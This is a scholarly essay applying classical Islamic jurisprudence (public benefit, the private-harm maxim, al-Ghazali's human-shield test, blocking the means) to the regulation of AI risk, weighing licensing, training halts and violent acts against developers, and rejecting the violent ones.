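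Ibn Ashur drew a similar division but was stricter about the top level. He thought few benefits concern the whole Muslim community equally. His examples include defending it from its enemies, holding it together, keeping Mecca and Medina in Muslim hands, and preserving the Quran from loss or alteration. The next level covers benefits to large groups, such as the people of a country. Courts are one example, and treaties that protect Muslim merchants abroad are another. Contracts between individuals mostly benefit particular people. Preventing a worldwide AI catastrophe would belong at the top, since an event that destroyed the whole community would end every other benefit on his list.

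### Bearing a private harm to avert a general one

When a private interest conflicts with a public one, jurists cite the maxim that people must bear a private harm to avert a general harm. Article 26 of the Majalla states the maxim and gives the example of stopping an ignorant physician from practising. *The Principle* (Qutb Al-Raysouni, 2014) discusses its current uses in medicine and the environment.

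The Hanafi jurist Ibn Nujaym (d. 1563) collected older applications. If a privately owned wall leans over a public road, the owner must pull it down. Nobody may open a cookshop in a row of cloth merchants. The person who loses out is not always at fault, since shifting ground can make a wall lean.

The maxim is limited by another, which forbids removing a harm by inflicting an equal one. Yaqeen Institute's *Uncovering the Bedrock*, a primer on legal maxims, gives the example of a man whose neighbour's property leaks harmful substances onto his land. He may not divert them onto a third person's land. The two maxims are compatible only if the general harm is greater than the private one. An official can't justify one person's death merely because it would spare the public an inconvenience.

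Abu Hanifa did not let courts take control of a free adult's affairs merely because the man was wasting his money. Al-Marghinani explained that doing so would disregard the man's humanity and treat him like an animal, a worse injury than losing wealth. But Abu Hanifa reportedly made an exception for three kinds of people: the ignorant physician, the reckless mufti, and the bankrupt carrier who takes payment for transport he can't provide. They endanger the public, so restricting them is the lesser harm.

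The restriction is also narrow. Under Article 964 of the Majalla, authorities may stop an ignorant physician from practising, but he can still manage his own property, for example by selling his house or running a shop.

### Barring an unsafe AI developer

Comparing the ignorant physician to an AI developer is a new application of these jurists' rule. The comparison works well in some respects. Patients can't easily judge a physician's skill, and the public can't judge whether a company has tested an AI system properly. In both cases the restriction deprives someone of a livelihood or a profit, not of life. The Hanafi jurist Ibn 'Abidin (d. 1836) described the ignorant physician as someone who gives people a deadly drug and can't undo its effects once it takes hold. A company that releases an AI system for anyone to download is in a similar position if the system turns out to be dangerous.

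A company's AI system might give users detailed help with making a virus, and the company might release the next version without fixing the fault, even after outside testers report it. A regulator who then barred the company from releasing such systems would be acting on a record of failure, as when barring a physician who has already poisoned patients. The regulator could still let the company sell its other products.

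A company may have a clean record, yet its critics may believe that a system it plans to build will escape human control. A court can test a physician's ignorance against established medicine and the testimony of competent physicians. There is no comparable body of knowledge about controlling AI systems more capable than people, and experts disagree about whether the danger is real. If the critics are right, even the most careful company may be ignorant in Ibn 'Abidin's sense.

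The critics' argument would then apply to the whole profession. The patients of one bad physician who is barred can go to a better one, but they would have no treatment if every physician in the city were barred. A general ban on advanced AI would likewise harm many people besides the developers, including patients who might have benefited from a new drug. The loss would no longer be purely private, so a jurist would have to compare two public interests, and the maxim would not determine which should prevail.

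Modern medical regulation suggests measures between ignoring a suspicion and imposing a permanent ban, although the rules come from states, not classical jurists. The Saudi Ministry of Health's *Dr. Al-Rabeeah Issues a Resolution Sacking a Consultant Physician* (2014) describes the case closest to proven incompetence, in which the minister cancelled a consultant's licence after a body chaired by a judge found the consultant guilty of malpractice. Al Nasseri's *Doctor suspended over patient's death* reports that Oman's health ministry suspended a doctor as a precaution until it completed an investigation.

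A licensing system goes further, because it restricts people before anyone suspects them. The Tribunal of Cairo's *Doctor Latif Effendi Zaki v. Ministry of Interior* (1916) concerned an 1891 Egyptian order that required anyone practising medicine to have both a recognized certificate and a government licence. The health department had refused to license a doctor with a past conviction for rape. The tribunal decided that the department could refuse a qualified applicant for serious reasons and owed this doctor no compensation. His qualifications were not in doubt, so the department had acted on the danger he might pose to patients.

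Yaqeen Institute's primer contains the principles needed to justify such measures in Islamic terms. Doubt about whether someone is liable does not make him liable, but jurists may forbid or require an action to prevent harm if the risk is substantial. Some, for instance, would stop an insolvent man from selling his property in case he hides assets from his creditors. They need not prove that he has hidden anything, though his insolvency is an established fact.

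The rule on craftsmen's liability is another model, and it applies to a whole trade. Hassan explains that when most craftsmen are honest, a judge accepts a craftsman's oath that he lost the goods through no fault of his own, and the customer must prove otherwise. When dishonesty becomes common, the judge holds the craftsman liable because his account now contradicts what usually happens. By analogy, if AI companies repeatedly concealed dangerous test results, a jurist could require every company to prove its safety claims. This argument would need evidence about how companies behave, and it supports a heavier burden of proof more easily than a permanent ban.

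### The Muslim community and humanity

A "general" harm might mean one that threatens Muslims as a community or one that threatens people regardless of religion. Classical examples often suggest the first meaning. When al-Ghazali imagined an enemy army using captives as a shield, the public he wanted to save was all Muslims. He also held that passengers on a sinking ship may not throw one of their number overboard to save the rest, because the danger threatens only a few Muslims. Ibn Ashur's short list of benefits at the highest level likewise concerns the Muslim community.

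Some classical wording sounds broader than it is. Al-Ghazali wrote of "all creation", but his examples were people who threatened the religion of Muslims. Al-Bukhari defined a right of God as a general benefit to the world, but one of his examples was the sanctity of the Kaaba, which Muslims face in prayer. Mtupah, a modern writer, is just as ambiguous. He says the law's rules are meant to suit all mankind, but in the next sentence he says all responsible human beings are equal before it and adds "believers" in brackets.

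Principled reasons support the narrower reading. Islamic law primarily addresses people who accept it, and a Muslim ruler has authority only over his own subjects. Religion is one of the five goods, and Muslims and non-Muslims understand it differently, so a public that included everyone would not agree on what protecting it required or who should decide.

Other texts support the wider reading. Al-Ghazali's definition of benefit refers to what the law intends for creation, and Laludin and Ali argue that every society recognizes the five goods because no society could survive without them. Qur'an 21:107 describes the Prophet's mission as a mercy to the worlds. The Moroccan jurist 'Allal al-Fasi (d. 1974) held that the general purpose of the law is to cultivate the earth and preserve an order in which people can live together on it. Even Ibn Ashur, in a broader statement about the law's purpose,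 connected the good order of the community with the soundness of the human species. The Hanafi view of inviolability also supports the wider reading.

None of these arguments is conclusive. A mercy to the worlds might reach people through their conversion, and a rule against killing foreigners does not by itself make their safety part of one's own public interest. But the classical examples about "all Muslims" do not settle the question either. Al-Ghazali brings up the captives when discussing war against non-Muslims, so it is unsurprising that he did not count the enemy among the people to be saved. He was not considering whether Muslims should help stop a plague in a country they were at peace with.

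The wider reading, which includes all living people in the public, is most convincing for the protection of life and least convincing for the protection of religion. A jurist can count a Brazilian Catholic's survival as part of the general benefit without claiming to know what would protect her faith. Counting survival is enough for most arguments about AI catastrophe. The wider reading does not depend on whether the public also includes people not yet born.

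### What changes when the public is wider

If a catastrophe threatened everyone, both readings would class it as a general harm, since every Muslim would be in danger. They differ when a danger is large but not worldwide. For example, a company in a Muslim country might develop an AI system that would improve every hospital there but also make it much easier for criminals to shut down water supplies in several distant non-Muslim countries.

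On the narrower reading, the hospitals provide a general benefit and the people in danger are not part of the public. The government might still have duties to foreigners under treaties or the Hanafi doctrine of inviolability, but it would not be comparing two parts of the same public interest. On the wider reading, the hospitals serve one country and the danger threatens several, so the danger is at least as general as the benefit. It may rank higher because people can't live without water.

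Defining the public as all of humanity, rather than all Muslims, can also lower the rank of an interest that only Muslims share. Muslims make up about a quarter of humanity, so a benefit that reached every Muslim and nobody else would change from a universal interest to the interest of a large group.

The two readings also differ in the private losses a jurist could impose. On the narrower reading, a Muslim company might have to give up profits for the sake of the Muslim community. On the wider one, an entire Muslim country could have to accept a loss for the sake of humanity. Suppose governments agreed to limit the most powerful AI systems, and a poor Muslim country had hoped to use such systems to catch up with richer ones. Its loss would be particular compared with humanity's safety, even if it affected fifty million people.

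That country could reasonably object that it had done little to create the danger. The maxim does not resolve this objection, because the owner of the leaning wall must also bear a loss he may not have caused. But the maxim applies only when there is a real difference between the two harms. If limits on AI left the country without medicines it could not get elsewhere, it would lose lives too. Richer countries might have to supply those medicines before they could claim that the country was bearing the lesser harm.

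It is even harder to say who could speak for such a wide public. Under the Majalla's rule on fires, being right about the public interest does not give a private person the authority to act for it. Someone who pulls down a house on the authorities' orders to stop a fire from spreading is not liable to its owner, but someone who does so on his own initiative must pay, even if he stops the fire.

No ruler has that authority over humanity. Governments can bind their own countries by treaty, and Ibn Ashur's example of treaties for merchants shows that Muslim rulers could secure a large public benefit by negotiating with non-Muslims. But some governments would stay outside any treaty, and others might not represent their people. Muslim jurists can advise Muslims about their duties, including the communal obligation to prevent harm, but they cannot order a non-Muslim company to close. A jurist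 who adopts the wider reading would therefore count everyone's life while recognizing that most people have not asked him to speak for them.

### Oppression in the name of the public

Governments can use the general benefit as an excuse for oppression. Gorak-Sosnowska notes that rulers have repeatedly appealed to maslaha to legitimize their actions. The Muslim scholar 'Abdullah ibn Yabis raised a related objection to Mahmud Shaltut, a head of al-Azhar in Cairo, who had written that God's law is found wherever there is a benefit. In a reply quoted in *The Rectification of the Dictionary of Verbal Prohibitions* (2006), Ibn Yabis asked whose benefit Shaltut meant, since one group's gain may be another's loss and both can't be God's law.

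Al-Ghazali's examples make the objection more serious. His leading case of a benefit to everyone is the execution of a religious dissident, and Laludin and Ali report that in *al-Mustasfa* he also used a seditious heretic's execution to illustrate the protection of religion. The dissident is as much a part of creation as his accusers, yet al-Ghazali counted only the harm he might do to others. A government that feared AI catastrophe could treat critics the same way. It might claim that a minority's private schools teach people to misuse AI, then close them or monitor everyone who attended.

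Al-Ghazali's own safeguard was to limit what rulers may do. He said that even scholars who disagreed about benefit as a basis for rulings agreed that rulers may consider it when choosing discretionary punishments. A ruler may pardon an offender whom kindness would reform and punish one whom it would embolden, but he may not make a discretionary punishment as severe as the fixed penalties for crimes such as theft. Al-Ghazali then raised the counterargument that lighter punishments do not deter some offenders, that Malik allowed heavier ones, and that perhaps the only way to stop a heretic is to remove him from the earth. The limit was therefore already disputed, and the pressure to abandon it came from cases involving the people the public fears most.

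As a safeguard, Mtupah requires a benefit to be general and not to serve a particular person, family or group. This would rule out an AI law written to enrich a ruler's relatives. It offers less protection against a rule that formally applies to everyone but burdens one minority almost exclusively, such as a ban on encrypted messages in a country where only that minority has reason to fear the police.

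Ibn Yabis proposed looking for God's law in the Quran and the Prophet's example rather than in whatever people see as beneficial. That would prevent a ruler from setting aside a clear text because he found it inconvenient. But no text mentions AI, so jurists would still have to interpret general rules, and a ruler could favour the jurists who agreed with him.

The limits on the private-harm maxim are more useful against oppression, because officials must identify the loss they want to impose and show that it is the lesser harm. Closing a minority's schools, for example, would do serious harm by depriving its children of their education, while the danger would be a guess about what a few pupils might do. Yaqeen Institute's principle that doubt alone creates no liability also requires evidence against particular people, not just their community. These protections depend on a court that can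 rule against the government. Al-Raysouni also discusses the maxim that a leader must act in his people's interests, but it protects nobody if the leader alone decides what those interests are.

Medical discipline provides a modern comparison. Dawn's *Private settlements cannot override medical misconduct* reports that a Pakistani tribunal refused to treat disciplinary proceedings against doctors as private disputes, because the proceedings protect patients and public confidence. The tribunal also held that misconduct may deserve discipline even without conclusive proof of physical injury. A similar body for AI could act before a disaster without relying on an official's suspicion if it had written standards and the accused could answer the charge. The standards would have to describe conduct, such as concealing test results, so that a developer's religion or politics could not count as evidence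 of danger.

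## Al-Ghazali's test: necessary, certain and universal

In *al-Mustasfa*, his treatise on legal theory, al-Ghazali considered a case in which protecting the public seemed to require killing innocent people. He permitted the killing only if the benefit was necessary, certain and universal. Some later jurists applied these conditions to every unattested benefit. If they were right, a Muslim jurist could support almost no rule about AI risk, because almost no prediction about AI is certain.

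Ebrahim Moosa notes in *Islamic Legal Thought* (2013), edited by Arabi, Powers and Spectorsky, that al-Ghazali discussed benefit under the heading "suspect sources". Al-Ghazali accused people who followed benefits foreign to revelation of inventing their own legislation, but he saw no reason to dispute a benefit that preserved a purpose already known from the Quran, the Prophet's example or scholarly consensus.

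### Shooting at the captives

An enemy army advances behind a line of Muslim prisoners. If the defenders hold back, the enemy will overrun Muslim territory, kill everyone there and then kill the prisoners too. If the defenders shoot, they will kill Muslims who have committed no offence.

Al-Ghazali argued that the law's purpose is to stop killing altogether and, where that is impossible, to reduce it. Jurists know this from too many rulings to list. The prisoners will die whatever the defenders do, so shooting serves that purpose better than holding back. He admitted, however, that no particular ruling supports killing an innocent person as a means to that end.

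Ordinary analogy therefore can't settle the case. Qomariyah (1994), in *Al-Ghazālī's Theory of Munasaba*, explains that al-Ghazali usually looked for a benefit resembling one behind an existing ruling, even on another subject. For example, jurists forbid a small amount of date wine, though it intoxicates nobody, because it leads to drinking more. They likewise forbid an unrelated man and woman to be alone together because it may lead to fornication. Shooting the captives has no such parallel and is supported only by the general pattern of the law, so al-Ghazali looked for three features that could make up for the missing precedent.

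The benefit must be necessary, which here means that lives depend on it and nothing less drastic will save them. It must be certain. On Qomariyah's account, the jurist has to ask whether the hoped-for benefit will really follow, so it isn't enough to know that the enemy is murderous if shooting might not stop him. And it must be universal, meaning that it belongs to the whole community and not to some group within it.

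### The fortress, the ship and the famine

In the first contrasting case, the enemy is inside a fortress and again uses a Muslim as a shield. Al-Ghazali held that the besiegers may not shoot, because they can do without the fortress and can't be sure of taking it. Qomariyah classifies the case only as one that lacks certainty, because the walls may still protect the enemy after the prisoner is dead. The lack of necessity matters at least as much to governments, since a valuable military objective doesn't become a necessity just because an army has begun besieging it.

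In the second case, a ship will sink unless the passengers throw one person overboard. The case seems to meet the tests of necessity and certainty, since everyone will otherwise drown and the lighter ship will float. Al-Ghazali still forbade it because the benefit is not universal: the passengers are a limited number of people, and their deaths would not destroy the Muslim community. He added that nothing singles out one passenger for drowning, and that choosing him by lot has no basis in the law. The passengers also could not justify the killing by analogy with the law of retaliation, which takes a life to protect lives. As Qomariyah reports his argument, the analogy fails because retaliation is a punishment for a crime and drowning a passenger would itself be a crime.

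Al-Ghazali likewise did not allow starving people to kill and eat one of their group. But he allowed amputating a diseased hand to save a patient's life, because this injures a man for his own sake, as bloodletting does, and the law has many examples of that.

The prisoners are doomed anyway, but so is the passenger if the ship goes down, and so is the man whose companions want to eat him. Al-Ghazali allowed the killing only in the captives case, so being doomed is not enough to justify it, and universality must make most of the difference.

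Al-Ghazali also considered a troublemaker who incites tyrants to kill people and seize their property, but who has not committed a crime punishable by death. He said that the authorities may not execute the man, because life imprisonment is enough to contain him. He then imagined an opponent objecting that governments change quickly in troubled times, so the man may escape and do worse. Al-Ghazali replied that this is guesswork, since the man might never escape, and that nobody may kill for an imagined benefit.

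Al-Ghazali partly relaxed this position when the opponent supposed that the man's lifelong record made general harm highly probable. He conceded that a jurist might then reasonably decide in favour of execution, and said that the man, unlike the prisoners, would at least have committed crimes.

### When near-certainty is enough

One objection to the certainty condition is that defenders watching an army approach don't know for certain that it will exterminate everyone. They infer it with preponderant probability, meaning a belief strong enough to act on but short of certainty. Al-Ghazali acknowledged that this uncertainty had led the Iraqi jurists of his own Shafi'i school to record two opinions on the captives.

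Al-Ghazali permitted shooting only with certainty or a belief close to it. He wrote that particular individuals count for little beside a near-certain danger that is universal and very grave. Qomariyah also finds this shift in *al-Mustasfa*, where al-Ghazali first says that killing the captives may, in some conditions, rest on a merely presumed benefit, and later accepts one that is definite or close to definite.

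So al-Ghazali accepts near-certainty when the stake is universal, but this is a small concession. A modern analyst might multiply a one in a thousand chance of extinction by eight billion lives, get eight million expected deaths, and conclude that these outweigh the death of one innocent person. Al-Ghazali's remark doesn't support using that calculation to justify killing someone. A universal danger can make up for a slight lack of certainty, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence that the danger is real and that the killing would avert it.

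### Whether numbers of lives can be compared

In Qomariyah's account of the ship case, al-Ghazali held that the interest of many people does not always outweigh the interest of one, so the passengers may not kill one innocent person simply because there are more of them. He also refused to rank the victims, so one may not kill a non-Muslim under Muslim protection to save a Muslim, or a foolish and dissolute man to save a pious scholar.

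Yet the captives die for the sake of a much larger group, so al-Ghazali had to explain why their case was different. In *al-Mustasfa*, he raised the worry that his reasoning would justify killing a third of the Muslim community to save the other two thirds. He also insisted that if an attacker uses a Muslim as a shield against ten people, they may not kill that Muslim to save themselves. He argued that a group beyond counting has a different legal status from one that is merely larger.

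He supported this with a rule about marriage. Suppose a man knows that one of ten women is his sister but not which one. He may not marry any of them. If he knows only that she lives in a certain town, he may marry a woman from that town, although he still risks marrying his sister.

The comparison shows that the law sometimes treats uncountable groups differently, but it is weak support for killing. Jurists relax the marriage rule because a man otherwise couldn't marry anyone in the town. The captives case involves no such hardship, and the hardship doesn't explain why saving a town might justify killing when saving ten people would not.

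The comparison also leaves the threshold unclear, because "universal" could mean the destruction of the whole community, as in the captives case, or too many people to count, as in the marriage rule. An engineered epidemic that killed fifty million people and left billions alive would qualify only under the second reading, while extinction would qualify under both.

Other writers on benefit seem much more willing to decide by the number of people affected. *Raising Interests and Wisdom in the Legislation of the Prophet of Mercy* (2002), an Arabic study from the Islamic University of Madinah, gives priority to the interest that covers more people when two conflicting interests have the same rank and serve the same good, such as life. *The Ninth Source* likewise favors averting harm from the greatest number.

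These statements can be consistent with al-Ghazali's position. They concern which benefit to pursue, as when a rescue crew chooses between saving one trapped person and saving thirty, whereas he was asking whether someone may kill an innocent person to obtain a benefit.

### Taxing the rich to pay an army

If every unattested benefit had to be necessary, certain and universal, governments could do very little that revelation doesn't mention. One way to avoid this is to apply the three conditions only to overriding a protected right, and to hold ordinary regulation to a lower standard. Al-Ghazali's discussion of taxation, a few pages from his example of the captives, is a good test of that idea.

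Al-Ghazali asked whether a ruler may impose a new tax to support his troops. He answered no, as long as the soldiers had plenty of money. But if the treasury was empty and the soldiers would have to disperse to earn a living, so that people feared an invasion or a revolt, the ruler could tax the rich for as much as the army needed. Al-Ghazali reasoned that when two harms conflict, the law aims to avert the worse one, and that each taxpayer loses little compared with the life and property he would risk if nobody kept order.

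The tax's benefit is necessary, and it is close to universal because the whole country depends on the defence it funds, but it isn't certain. Al-Ghazali wrote of what people fear, and he did not require the ruler to prove that the enemy would invade or that the tax would stop an invasion.

The tax supports the thesis, since it is a public measure that goes ahead without certainty. But property is one of the five goods, and the taxpayers have done nothing to forfeit theirs, so the tax also overrides a protected right. The thesis therefore can't rely simply on a distinction between rights and regulation.

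Al-Ghazali said that the tax, unlike the killing of captives, has specific models in the law. A child's guardian may spend the child's money on repairing irrigation channels or buying medicine, accepting a definite loss in the hope of a greater gain. But no guardian may kill one of his wards to benefit the rest. This explanation suggests that the strict conditions apply when someone proposes an act for which the law has no model, and killing the innocent is the leading example.

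Al-Ghazali's other rulings mostly fit the test. In *Shifāʾ al-ghalīl*, he left discretionary punishments to rulers because text and consensus had already entrusted the matter to them. According to Qomariyah, he also defended the practice of giving drinkers the heavier penalty prescribed for slander, because drinkers had come to despise the old penalty and drunken people tend to slander others. He required neither certainty nor universality there, but the courts were flogging offenders.

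Al-Ghazali rejected letting police beat confessions out of suspected thieves, even though thieves usually hide their guilt and the beatings might recover a lot of stolen property. He objected that the practice punishes a man before anyone has proved the crime and puts property above the safety of his body. He reached this conclusion by weighing those two interests, without needing the three conditions. This suggests that even non-lethal measures face a higher standard when they physically injure innocent people.

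Al-Ghazali did not entirely exclude benefits below the level of necessity. Qomariyah argues that he became stricter with age. In *Shifāʾ al-ghalīl* he was willing to base a ruling on an unattested benefit in the needs tier, but in *al-Mustasfa* he accepted only the necessity tier unless the law supplied more specific support. On the later view, a rule that only made life more convenient would not pass without such support.

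The tax also has limits. *The Ninth Source*, which presents the tax as Maliki doctrine, says that the ruler should collect it at harvest or when other income arrives, to avoid turning people against him. It also records an objection that he could borrow the money instead. Al-Shatibi replied that borrowing is appropriate when the treasury expects revenue, but that the ruler may tax when its prospects are poor.

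### Later jurists and the three conditions

Al-Baydawi, a later Shafi'i, stated as a general rule that an unattested benefit counts only if it is necessary, certain and universal, as in the captives case. Taj al-Din al-Subki (d. 1370), of the same school, held in his *Jam' al-jawami'* that al-Ghazali set these conditions for accepting a benefit conclusively, not for accepting it at all. This reading is more plausible because it leaves room for the tax. *The condition of interest between amplitude and narrowness* (Al-Najran, 2023), a study of jurists after al-Ghazali up to al-Qarafi, explains that they took so much trouble over such conditions because the conditions determine how jurists apply unattested benefits and how far the influence of those benefits extends.

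Maliki jurists relaxed the test substantially. *The Ninth Source* lists three limits in their school: the benefit must agree with the aims of the law, make sense to reasonable people, and relieve a real hardship. None of these requires certainty or universality. The Malikis' main reason was that the Prophet's Companions did many things after his death that nobody had done in his lifetime. The Malikis also accepted a less qualified caliph when a better candidate existed, on the ground that a short period of chaos could produce more injustice than years of mediocre rule, a political forecast that nobody could be certain of.

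Al-Qarafi went further and accused the other schools of inconsistency. They denied that unattested benefit was a principle, he wrote, but relied on it whenever they ruled on particular cases. Al-Tufi, a Hanbali, let benefit restrict even a clear text or an agreed ruling in worldly dealings. *The Ninth Source* rejects his position, doubting that a definite benefit could ever conflict with a definite text.

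A jurist can relax the conditions for ordinary rules without becoming more willing to kill. The Maliki school accepted unattested benefit most readily, yet an Arabic chapter on human shields lists Malik himself among the jurists reported to have forbidden shooting at an enemy with Muslims in its midst. The chapter is among the files that the CIA released from Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad. It also quotes the Maliki commentator al-Qurtubi (d. 1273) on Qur'an 48:25, in which God holds back from punishing Mecca because unknown believers live there. Al-Qurtubi inferred that an army must spare unbelievers if it can't harm them without harming a believer. But he made an exception for a shield whose death would satisfy al-Ghazali's three conditions, and thought that nobody should dispute it.

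Some Hanafis were more permissive. Al-Marghinani allowed an army to shoot at a fortress with a Muslim prisoner or merchant inside if the archers aimed at the enemy. He argued that almost every fortress has some Muslim in it, so a prohibition would make war impossible. He also called the prisoner's death a private harm and said that defending Islam removes a general one. He thus used the maxim that justifies demolishing a leaning wall to justify killing a man. Al-Ghazali would not have accepted this without necessity and certainty.

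### How violent groups have used the case

Modern militants have stretched these rulings to excuse the killing of civilians. The heading of the Abbottabad chapter is broader than al-Ghazali's example. It covers shooting at unbelievers when Muslims, or anyone else whom it is unlawful to kill, are mixed among them. Almost any target in a city has such people nearby, whereas an army rarely attacks while holding prisoners in front of it. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, drew on the rulings about human shields to defend attacks that killed bystanders.

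One of the best-known replies came from Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, who had written legal manuals for militants and had once led al-Zawahiri's organization in Egypt. In 2007 he published a long revision of his views from an Egyptian prison that ruled out bombing hotels, buildings and public transport. His change of mind is open to suspicion because he was a prisoner of the government he had fought. Al-Zawahiri wrote a book-length rebuttal.

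The classical conditions give the same answer whether or not the bomber is sincere. People waiting at a bus station are not a shield, since no enemy is advancing behind them. Their deaths don't save the Muslim community from extermination, and the bomber can't know that they will achieve anything. A man who bombs a crowded bus is aiming at the passengers, so he fails to meet even al-Marghinani's requirement that archers aim at the enemy.

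### Three responses to AI risk

Applying these classical rulings to AI is a new argument, and the result depends mostly on what a proposed measure takes away and from whom.

A licensing rule might require a company to pass safety tests before it trained or released a powerful AI system. The company would lose time and money but keep its property, and nobody would lose their life. The rule resembles the tax more than the captives case, so a well-founded fear of serious harm could justify it without certainty. The limits on the tax would also apply, so officials could demand only as much testing as the danger required, just as the ruler could collect only what the army needed. The rule would easily satisfy the Maliki limits.

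A jurist who followed al-Baydawi would have more difficulty, since he could not call the benefit certain. He might still reach the same result by arguing that licences are already entrusted to rulers, as al-Ghazali did for discretionary punishments. This argument would be weaker than al-Ghazali's, because he could cite text and consensus for punishments, and neither exists about AI.

**A halt to training large models** is harder to classify. Suppose several governments stopped all training above a certain size for five years. Like the tax, the halt would take money and opportunities from people, not their lives, and governments could lift it. But each taxpayer gave up only a small part of his wealth, while a company that only trained large models would lose almost everything. Compensation from public funds would make the halt more like the tax by spreading the loss. Al-Shatibi's reply about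 borrowing also suggests that officials should first establish that milder measures, such as licences, would not be enough.

A halt might also lead to deaths by delaying new medicines. A jurist would not need the captives test to weigh that loss, since officials who stop a training run do not kill the patients who might have benefited. If he applied the test anyway, the halt would probably fail on certainty. Experts disagree about whether a catastrophe would happen without a halt, and a halt might not prevent one, because companies in other countries might continue the work. The halt would fail even if the test required only near-certainty, because neither the catastrophe nor the halt's success in preventing it is nearly certain.

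The tax is the better comparison for a temporary halt with compensation. It gives much weaker support for a permanent ban, because al-Ghazali allowed the tax only while the army lacked money.

**An act that would kill innocent people** is the only one of these responses that clearly has to meet all three conditions. A group or a state might plan to bomb a data centre with cleaners and technicians inside, and could plausibly claim universality if it feared extinction. But destroying one building would not remove the knowledge, copies of the AI system or the other data centres, so the benefit would be even less certain than the capture of al-Ghazali's fortress. The attack would also be unnecessary as long as governments could use licences, courts, treaties or a power cut.

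Murdering a leading researcher, who may not have broken any law, would be no easier to defend. Al-Ghazali would not let a ruler kill even a known troublemaker if prison could contain him, and he dismissed the fear of what the man might do later as guesswork.

The test would still be dangerous if a person's own conviction counted as certainty. Someone who firmly believes that AI will soon kill everyone might feel sure that all three conditions hold. According to Qomariyah, al-Ghazali's method guards against this by letting others examine a jurist's finding about an unattested benefit and accepting only the opinion that withstands their criticism. A private belief that most informed people dispute would not meet that standard. Al-Ghazali allowed for disagreement even with his own ruling on the captives, and said that a jurist might reasonably forbid the shooting.

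## How certain a harm must be

A jurist who justifies a rule about AI by analogy to al-Ghazali's army tax doesn't need to be certain that the harm will occur. He still has to decide how well founded the fear of it must be, since people can fear almost anything.

### Grades of belief

Jurists commonly distinguish four grades of belief. A person has certainty (yaqin) when he sees no real possibility of being wrong. He has a probable belief (zann) when he leans towards one answer but accepts that the other may be true, and a strong leaning counts as preponderant probability (ghalabat al-zann). He is in doubt (shakk) when two answers seem equally likely. Conjecture (wahm) is the answer he thinks less likely.

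The direction of prayer illustrates these levels of certainty. A worshipper standing in front of the Kaaba is certain of the direction. A traveller who works it out from the stars has preponderant probability, and may pray on that basis. If the sky is overcast and two directions seem equally likely, he is in doubt. If he faced a direction that all his evidence was against, he would be acting on conjecture.

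The Majalla includes the maxim that certainty is not removed by doubt, which means that an established fact stands until someone has good reason to think it has changed. A man who remembers washing for prayer, and then wonders whether he has since lost his purity, need not wash again. The Majalla also says that conjecture carries no weight. For example, if a house has a window above head height, the neighbour can't make the owner block it up because the owner might fetch a ladder and look in.

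Jurists seldom require certainty in practical matters because it is seldom available. Judges rely on witnesses who might be lying, and physicians prescribe drugs that might not work. 'Izz al-Din ibn 'Abd al-Salam, the source of Ibn Ashur's rule about removing the weightier harm, pointed out that merchants travel because they expect to profit and farmers plough because they expect a crop. He thought it ignorant to give up such benefits just because expectations are occasionally wrong. In *Al-Dharā'iʿ dalam Ijtihad Menurut al-Qarāfiyy dan al-Shāṭibiyy*, a Malay-language study of two Maliki jurists, Abdul Majid (2023) likewise explains that a strong supposition of harm has the same standing as certainty.

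Both maxims support leaving things as they are, which usually helps a company that wants to release a new AI system. Jurists presume that worldly dealings are permitted, and doubt about whether the system is safe doesn't cancel that presumption. But the maxim doesn't determine which established fact to start from, so an opponent could start from the fact that people are alive and have a right to remain so, and argue that doubt about the system doesn't cancel that either.

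### Judging an act by its consequences

Blocking the means (sadd al-dhara'i') is the practice of forbidding an otherwise permitted act because it leads to something forbidden. Its best-known proof is Qur'an 6:108, which tells Muslims not to insult the gods of idolaters because they might insult God in return. Ibn al-Qayyim (d. 1350) compared the practice to medicine, where a doctor who wants to cure a disease also forbids the patient whatever causes it.

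The Muslim in the verse might insult an idol out of sincere devotion. God will judge his intention, but jurists forbid the act because of its result. *The Tenth Source*, an English account of this doctrine in the Maliki school, concludes from such cases that intentions matter for reward and punishment in the next world, while rules for this world depend mainly on results. A developer's sincere hope of curing cancer would therefore not settle whether he may release a dangerous system.

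Jurists call the wider duty behind this practice the consideration of consequences. Al-Shatibi held that a jurist should not rule on an act before considering what it leads to. The duty sometimes favours leniency. Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) reportedly stopped a companion from rebuking Mongol soldiers for drinking wine. He said that God forbade wine because it distracts people from prayer, but that it was keeping these men from killing and looting.

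For the same reason, Maliki jurists sometimes permit a means they would normally block. According to *The Tenth Source*, Muslims may pay a hostile state to leave them alone if they are too weak to resist it, even though the money strengthens an enemy. A jurist considering a ban on an AI system would therefore have to examine the consequences of the ban as well as those of the system.

The schools disagree about the status of blocking the means. *Statistical Evaluation of Conduciveness in Sadd al-Dharāʾiʿ* (Shamsuddin, 2024) reports that Malikis and Hanbalis treat it as a basic principle, that Shafi'is and Hanafis rule in line with it in some cases but do not recognize it as a separate principle, and that the literalist Zahiri school rejects it. The Malay article *Pemikiran Imam Al-Syafi'i mengenai Sadd Al-Dhara`i' sebagai Sumber Hukum* finds that al-Shafi'i often applied it indirectly. Al-Qarafi,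 a Maliki, said that other schools also blocked means, though less than his own did.

Even some Malikis wanted to limit the blocking of means. Ibn al-'Arabi (d. 1148) discussed the guardian who buys property from the orphan in his care, which gives him an obvious opportunity to cheat. Malik allowed such purchases. Ibn al-'Arabi explained that jurists block a means only when it leads to something a text forbids, and that here God had entrusted the matter to the guardian. *The Tenth Source* disputes this limit, because Maliki jurists forbid acts that usually lead to harm whether or not a specific text mentions the harm.

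The dispute could affect rulings on AI. Revealed texts plainly forbid unjust killing, so a system that led to mass death would satisfy Ibn al-'Arabi's condition. Permanent human disempowerment without deaths might not satisfy it, because no text mentions it.

### Wells, grapes and credit sales

Al-Shatibi sorted acts into four classes according to how regularly they lead to harm. In his example of certain harm, someone digs a well just behind the door of a house, in the dark, so that whoever comes in will fall into it. Jurists forbid this and hold the digger liable. Al-Raysuni renders al-Shatibi's phrase as an "ordinary degree of certainty". The qualification is useful because a visitor might carry a lamp and avoid the well, but that possibility doesn't justify digging it.

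Al-Shatibi permitted acts that rarely cause harm, such as digging a well where people don't normally fall in or eating food that hardly ever makes anyone ill. He reasoned that almost nothing people do is purely beneficial, and that the law is based on what usually happens. Growing grapes is another standard example. Kamali (2013), in *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*, explains that someone may turn the grapes into wine, but that jurists overlook this because the benefit is more likely.

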